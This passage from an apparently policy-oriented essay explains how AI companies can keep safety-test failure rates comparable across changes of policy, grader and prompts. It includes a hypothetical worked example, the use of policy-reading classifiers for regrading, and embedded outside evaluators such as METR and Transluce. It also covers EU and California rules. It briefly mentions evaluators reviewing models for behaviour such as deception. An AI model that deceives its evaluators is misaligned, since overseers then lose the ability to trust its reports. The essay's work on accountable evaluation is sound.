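4. Grade the same stored answers under the old and new policies. If the grader changes too, test each change separately.
5. Run the old and new models on the old and new prompts.
6. Report each conversion ratio with its interval and the counts behind it.
7. Recalculate past figures if the old answers still exist. If they don't, mark a break on the chart itself and not only in a footnote.
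8. Publish both series for a period announced in advance, such as two years.
9. Keep a dated log of every change, as Meta did for its enforcement figures until late 2024.

Companies already partly follow some of these steps. For example, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) announced that the overlap between the company's Standard set and the Production Benchmarks would end "in the near future", but gave no exact date. A date would have told readers how long they had to build a link.

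### A worked example

A hypothetical company tests its chatbot on 400 prompts about hate and 100 about harassment. In year 1, model A fails 20 of the hate prompts (5%) and 15 of the harassment prompts (15%). The company then merges the two categories into "abuse". Pooling the answers gives a failure rate of 7% (35 of 500), while an unweighted average of the two rates gives 10%.

Either figure is a reasonable summary, but the pooled rate depends on the number of prompts in each category. If the company added 300 harassment prompts of the same difficulty, model A would fail about 80 of 800 prompts, and its rate would rise from 7% to 10%. To prevent this, the company fixes the weights at 80% for hate and 20% for harassment, and publishes them. The rate then stays at 7% however many prompts each category has (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%).

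In year 2 the company releases model B, narrows the definition of abuse to leave out insults to public figures, and switches to a new grader. It reports a failure rate of 6.0%, down from 7.0%. To find out what caused the fall, it grades both models' answers to the same 500 prompts in all four ways:

| Policy | Grader | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 35 (7.0%) | 42 (8.4%) |
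| Old | New | 45 (9.0%) | 54 (10.8%) |
| New | Old | 21 (4.2%) | 25 (5.0%) |
| New | New | 25 (5.0%) | 30 (6.0%) |

For model A, the new grader alone raises the count from 35 to 45, a factor of 1.29. The new policy then lowers it from 45 to 25, a factor of 0.56. Together they multiply the count by 0.71:

published change = change between models × effect of the revision

30/35 = 30/25 × 25/35

0.86 = 1.20 × 0.71

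The published fall of 14% therefore hides a rise of 20%. Under the old policy and grader, the rise is also 20%, from 35 to 42.

The separate factors depend on which change comes first. If the company applies the new policy first, the factors are 0.60 for the policy and 1.19 for the grader, although their product is still 0.71. The order matters because the new grader finds 20 insults to public figures where the old one found 14, so the new policy removes more cases when it is applied second. Publishing all four counts avoids having to choose an order.

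The rise from 25 to 30 failures could still be due to chance. A difference of five failures cannot be significant at the 5% level under the McNemar test, no matter how many failures the two models share. The company can report that the test found no clear change, but it cannot report that model B is safer.

The conversion ratio of 0.71 is also uncertain. Suppose that 20 of model A's answers fail under both the old and new arrangements, 15 fail only under the old one and 5 only under the new one. The verdict has then changed for 20 answers, and an approximate interval is:

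95% interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(changed verdicts ÷ (old count × new count)))

0.71 × exp(±1.96 × √(20 ÷ (35 × 25))) = 0.53 to 0.96

With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.78. Running the model several times on the same 500 prompts would narrow it less, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

The company can regrade its stored answers from year 1 and publish 5.0% as the restated figure, so it needs the ratio only for years without stored answers. If it reported 8% in year 0 and didn't keep the answers, the estimate under the new rules is 5.7%, with a range of 4.2% to 7.7% that reflects only the uncertainty in the ratio. A chart should show that figure as an estimate.

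Finer labels would have provided part of the table without any regrading. If reviewers had marked the 14 insults to public figures in year 1, the company could have subtracted them from the 35 failures to get 21. Suppose 4 of the insults came from the hate prompts and 10 from the harassment prompts. In the crosswalk, 80% of the old hate failures and 33% of the old harassment failures would then count as abuse under the new policy. The new policy lowers the rate from 7.0% to 4.2% with the fixed weights, a ratio of 0.60, and from 10% to 4.5% with a plain average, a ratio of 0.45. Anyone who uses a published ratio therefore needs to know the weights.

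The company might also write 500 harder prompts. Suppose that under the new policy and grader, model A fails 60 of them and model B fails 75. Failures then rise by 25% from model A to model B on the new set, compared with 20% on the old one. These increases are fairly similar, so the choice of prompts has little effect on the trend.

### What AI testers can do again

AI testers can put a new question to an old model, and they can regrade every stored answer at little cost. In the US double-coding study of causes of death, statisticians could reclassify what doctors had written, but they could not ask the doctors new questions about people who had died years before. Police forces also cannot replay a crime to see how officers would record it today.

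A company that replaced its test in 2026 without running the old one alongside it could still create an overlap period in 2028, provided it had kept both tests and both models. If it had deleted the older model but kept its answers, it could still measure the effect of a new policy or grader, but not the effect of new prompts.

Because answers vary from run to run, testers should keep the first set of answers and use reruns to measure how much the score varies. They cannot rerun conversations with real users, because a user would have replied differently to a different answer. A company can therefore regrade only the stored sample for figures based on real use.

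### Regrading with a model that reads the policy

Many moderation classifiers learn one policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires collecting new examples and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that instead classify each item against a written policy supplied as input. A tester can give the same model the old policy and then the new one. The weights are open, so anyone can keep an unchanged copy of the model.

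In its internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. It also tested the models on a set of moderation examples from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot. For these two tests it reported F1, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags.

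| Model | All labels correct, internal test | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score could reflect much higher accuracy on each individual policy. If errors were independent, it would correspond to about 93% accuracy per policy with ten policies per item, or about 86% with five. OpenAI does not say how many policies each item had.

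An F1 of 82.9% could mean that the model misses 17 of every 100 violations and that 17 of every 100 flags are false. Errors that large could easily exceed the effect of a small revision. The test also used a fixed set of policies, so the results don't show whether verdicts change correctly when someone rewrites a policy. This is a serious gap because Alloula and colleagues found that graders often kept to their own definition of harm.

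Errors bias the ratio most when they differ between the two versions of a policy. The rate that a grader measures is:

measured rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the true failure rate is 7% under the old policy and 5% under the new one, so the true ratio is 0.71. A grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would measure 7.2% and 5.5%, for a ratio of 0.75. But if the wording of the new policy raises the grader's false-alarm rate to 3%, it would measure 7.4% under that policy. The ratio would then be 1.02, and the narrower definition would seem to have had no effect.

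People can estimate both error rates by labelling a sample under each policy, and then correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

For the new policy, this gives (7.35% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 5%. But the correction is imprecise when failures are rare. If people checked 500 harmless answers and the grader had flagged 3% of them, the margin of error on that 3% would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 6.6%.

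People should first check the answers whose verdicts changed (20 in the worked example). They should also check a random sample of the rest, because a grader that fails to apply the new policy leaves verdicts unchanged when they should have changed.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when developers lack enough examples to train a classifier for each risk, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed. Both conditions usually apply just after a category has changed. The models' written reasoning can help reviewers see why a verdict changed, although OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content that does not reflect the policy supplied. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

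### Objections

Companies often revise harm categories because the old ones may measure the wrong thing. That is a good reason to make the new series the headline, but readers still need the old series for a while to see whether an improvement came from the model or the definition. The company can report the old series in an appendix until the announced end date, or stop sooner if the old test is saturated.

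Double running also takes time, and companies release models every few weeks. But regrading is mostly computing work, and a company has to do it only once per revision, not for every release. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as too slow and expensive to apply easily to everything on a platform, but a safety test has far fewer answers to grade. The human checks and the crosswalk take more effort. A company could limit both by making its policy changes together once a year, with exceptions for urgent ones.

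Privacy is a harder problem because tests based on real use may contain personal details, and users may ask a company to delete their conversations. The company could keep rewritten versions with the details removed, but a rewrite may be easier or harder for a model than the original. Or it could keep only the detailed labels, which would let it regroup old results but not regrade them. If some conversations disappear between two gradings, the company should calculate the ratio only from those graded both times. It should also report how many it lost, since people may be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive subjects.

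Readers need the policies, the crosswalk, the weights and the counts, but the prompts can stay secret, since developers could train on them if they were published. If the prompts are secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to trust whoever runs it.

Finally, a company with several series can advertise the most flattering one. The company in the example could report a fall of 14%, though the like-for-like comparisons show rises of 20% and 25%. The best safeguard is to name the headline series, the weights and the end date of the old series before anyone sees the results, and to publish every cell of the table afterwards. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its frozen test, which is a short code calculated from the test files. The code changes if anyone edits the files, so an auditor could later confirm that the company had not altered the test. Publishing the code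 would not reveal the prompts.

### Who should hold the frozen tests

The company that makes a model is best placed to rerun a test, but it also benefits from a good result. An outside organization could hold the prompts, policies and grader, use them to test old and new models at fixed intervals, and publish the scores. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which could become the basis for such an arrangement.

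Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's task is the closest to a custodian's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of selected internal tests for behaviour such as deception, with access to many transcripts from past training and test runs. A custodian would need such transcripts to regrade old answers. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes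 similar terms for METR, which is due to sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and records of its behaviour in training and tests.

These projects are too short to maintain a series. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, gives six people four months, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed only that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses companies rather than single models, is a better precedent for the timing. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has just released something. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has also stressed repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

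Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI later released one of those models, the custodian's series would have a gap unless the agreement allowed publication then.

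A failure rate reveals much less than a description of how a company trains its models, so a custodian could reasonably ask for a contract that exempts scores, ratios and sample sizes from redaction. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research's terms allow OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A custodian of frozen tests could manage with less access than an investigator looking for hidden problems. It would mainly need permission to run the old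 models and a way to confirm that the company had not changed them.

It would also need steady funding. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That protects its independence, but a long series funded this way would depend on donors throughout. If all the tested companies paid a fee into a common fund, the funding would be more stable, and no single company could end the series by withdrawing.

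### What current rules require

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

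Several of the code's provisions would help people compare results over time. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including all relevant test results, how they scored the tests, and how scores compare across versions of the model. Each update must include a version number, a date, and an account of what changed and why. Companies must also keep a detailed description of their tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

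But the code does not require them to keep the full set of answers or rerun an old test when they replace it. They must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. At a failure rate of 7%, five samples would include no failures about 70% of the time. The comparison across versions is also of limited use here, because the code's definition refers to variants of the same model, not a model and its successor.

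The code comes closest to requiring comparability in its exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use it, a company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. That comparison makes sense only if both models were tested on the same benchmarks. However, it mainly checks dangerous abilities, and the four risks the code specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hate and harassment are not among them, though companies may identify other risks. Most of the detailed results go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

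California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, deals with changes to a company's safety framework, but none of its four main duties is to keep results comparable. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists these duties as publishing a framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting serious incidents. The pre-release reports must include assessments of catastrophic risk and details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

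Developers covered by the framework rules must review their framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Dropping a whole risk category, as OpenAI did with persuasion before the law existed, would probably qualify. Rewording a grader's instructions probably would not, though it can change a score more than dropping a category does. The rule requires developers to justify a material modification but not to measure its effect.

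Standards for reporting evaluations are at an early stage. Transluce will document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluators. This will help readers judge how independent a result is, but they also need to know which version of a test produced it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has issued guidance on comparisons over time, but companies do not have to follow it.

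A short rule on comparability could require companies to publish the previous model's score on the new version of an evaluation, along with the number of prompts, whenever they change the policy, grader or prompts behind a published safety score. OpenAI and Google already calculate such scores, so the extra work would be small.
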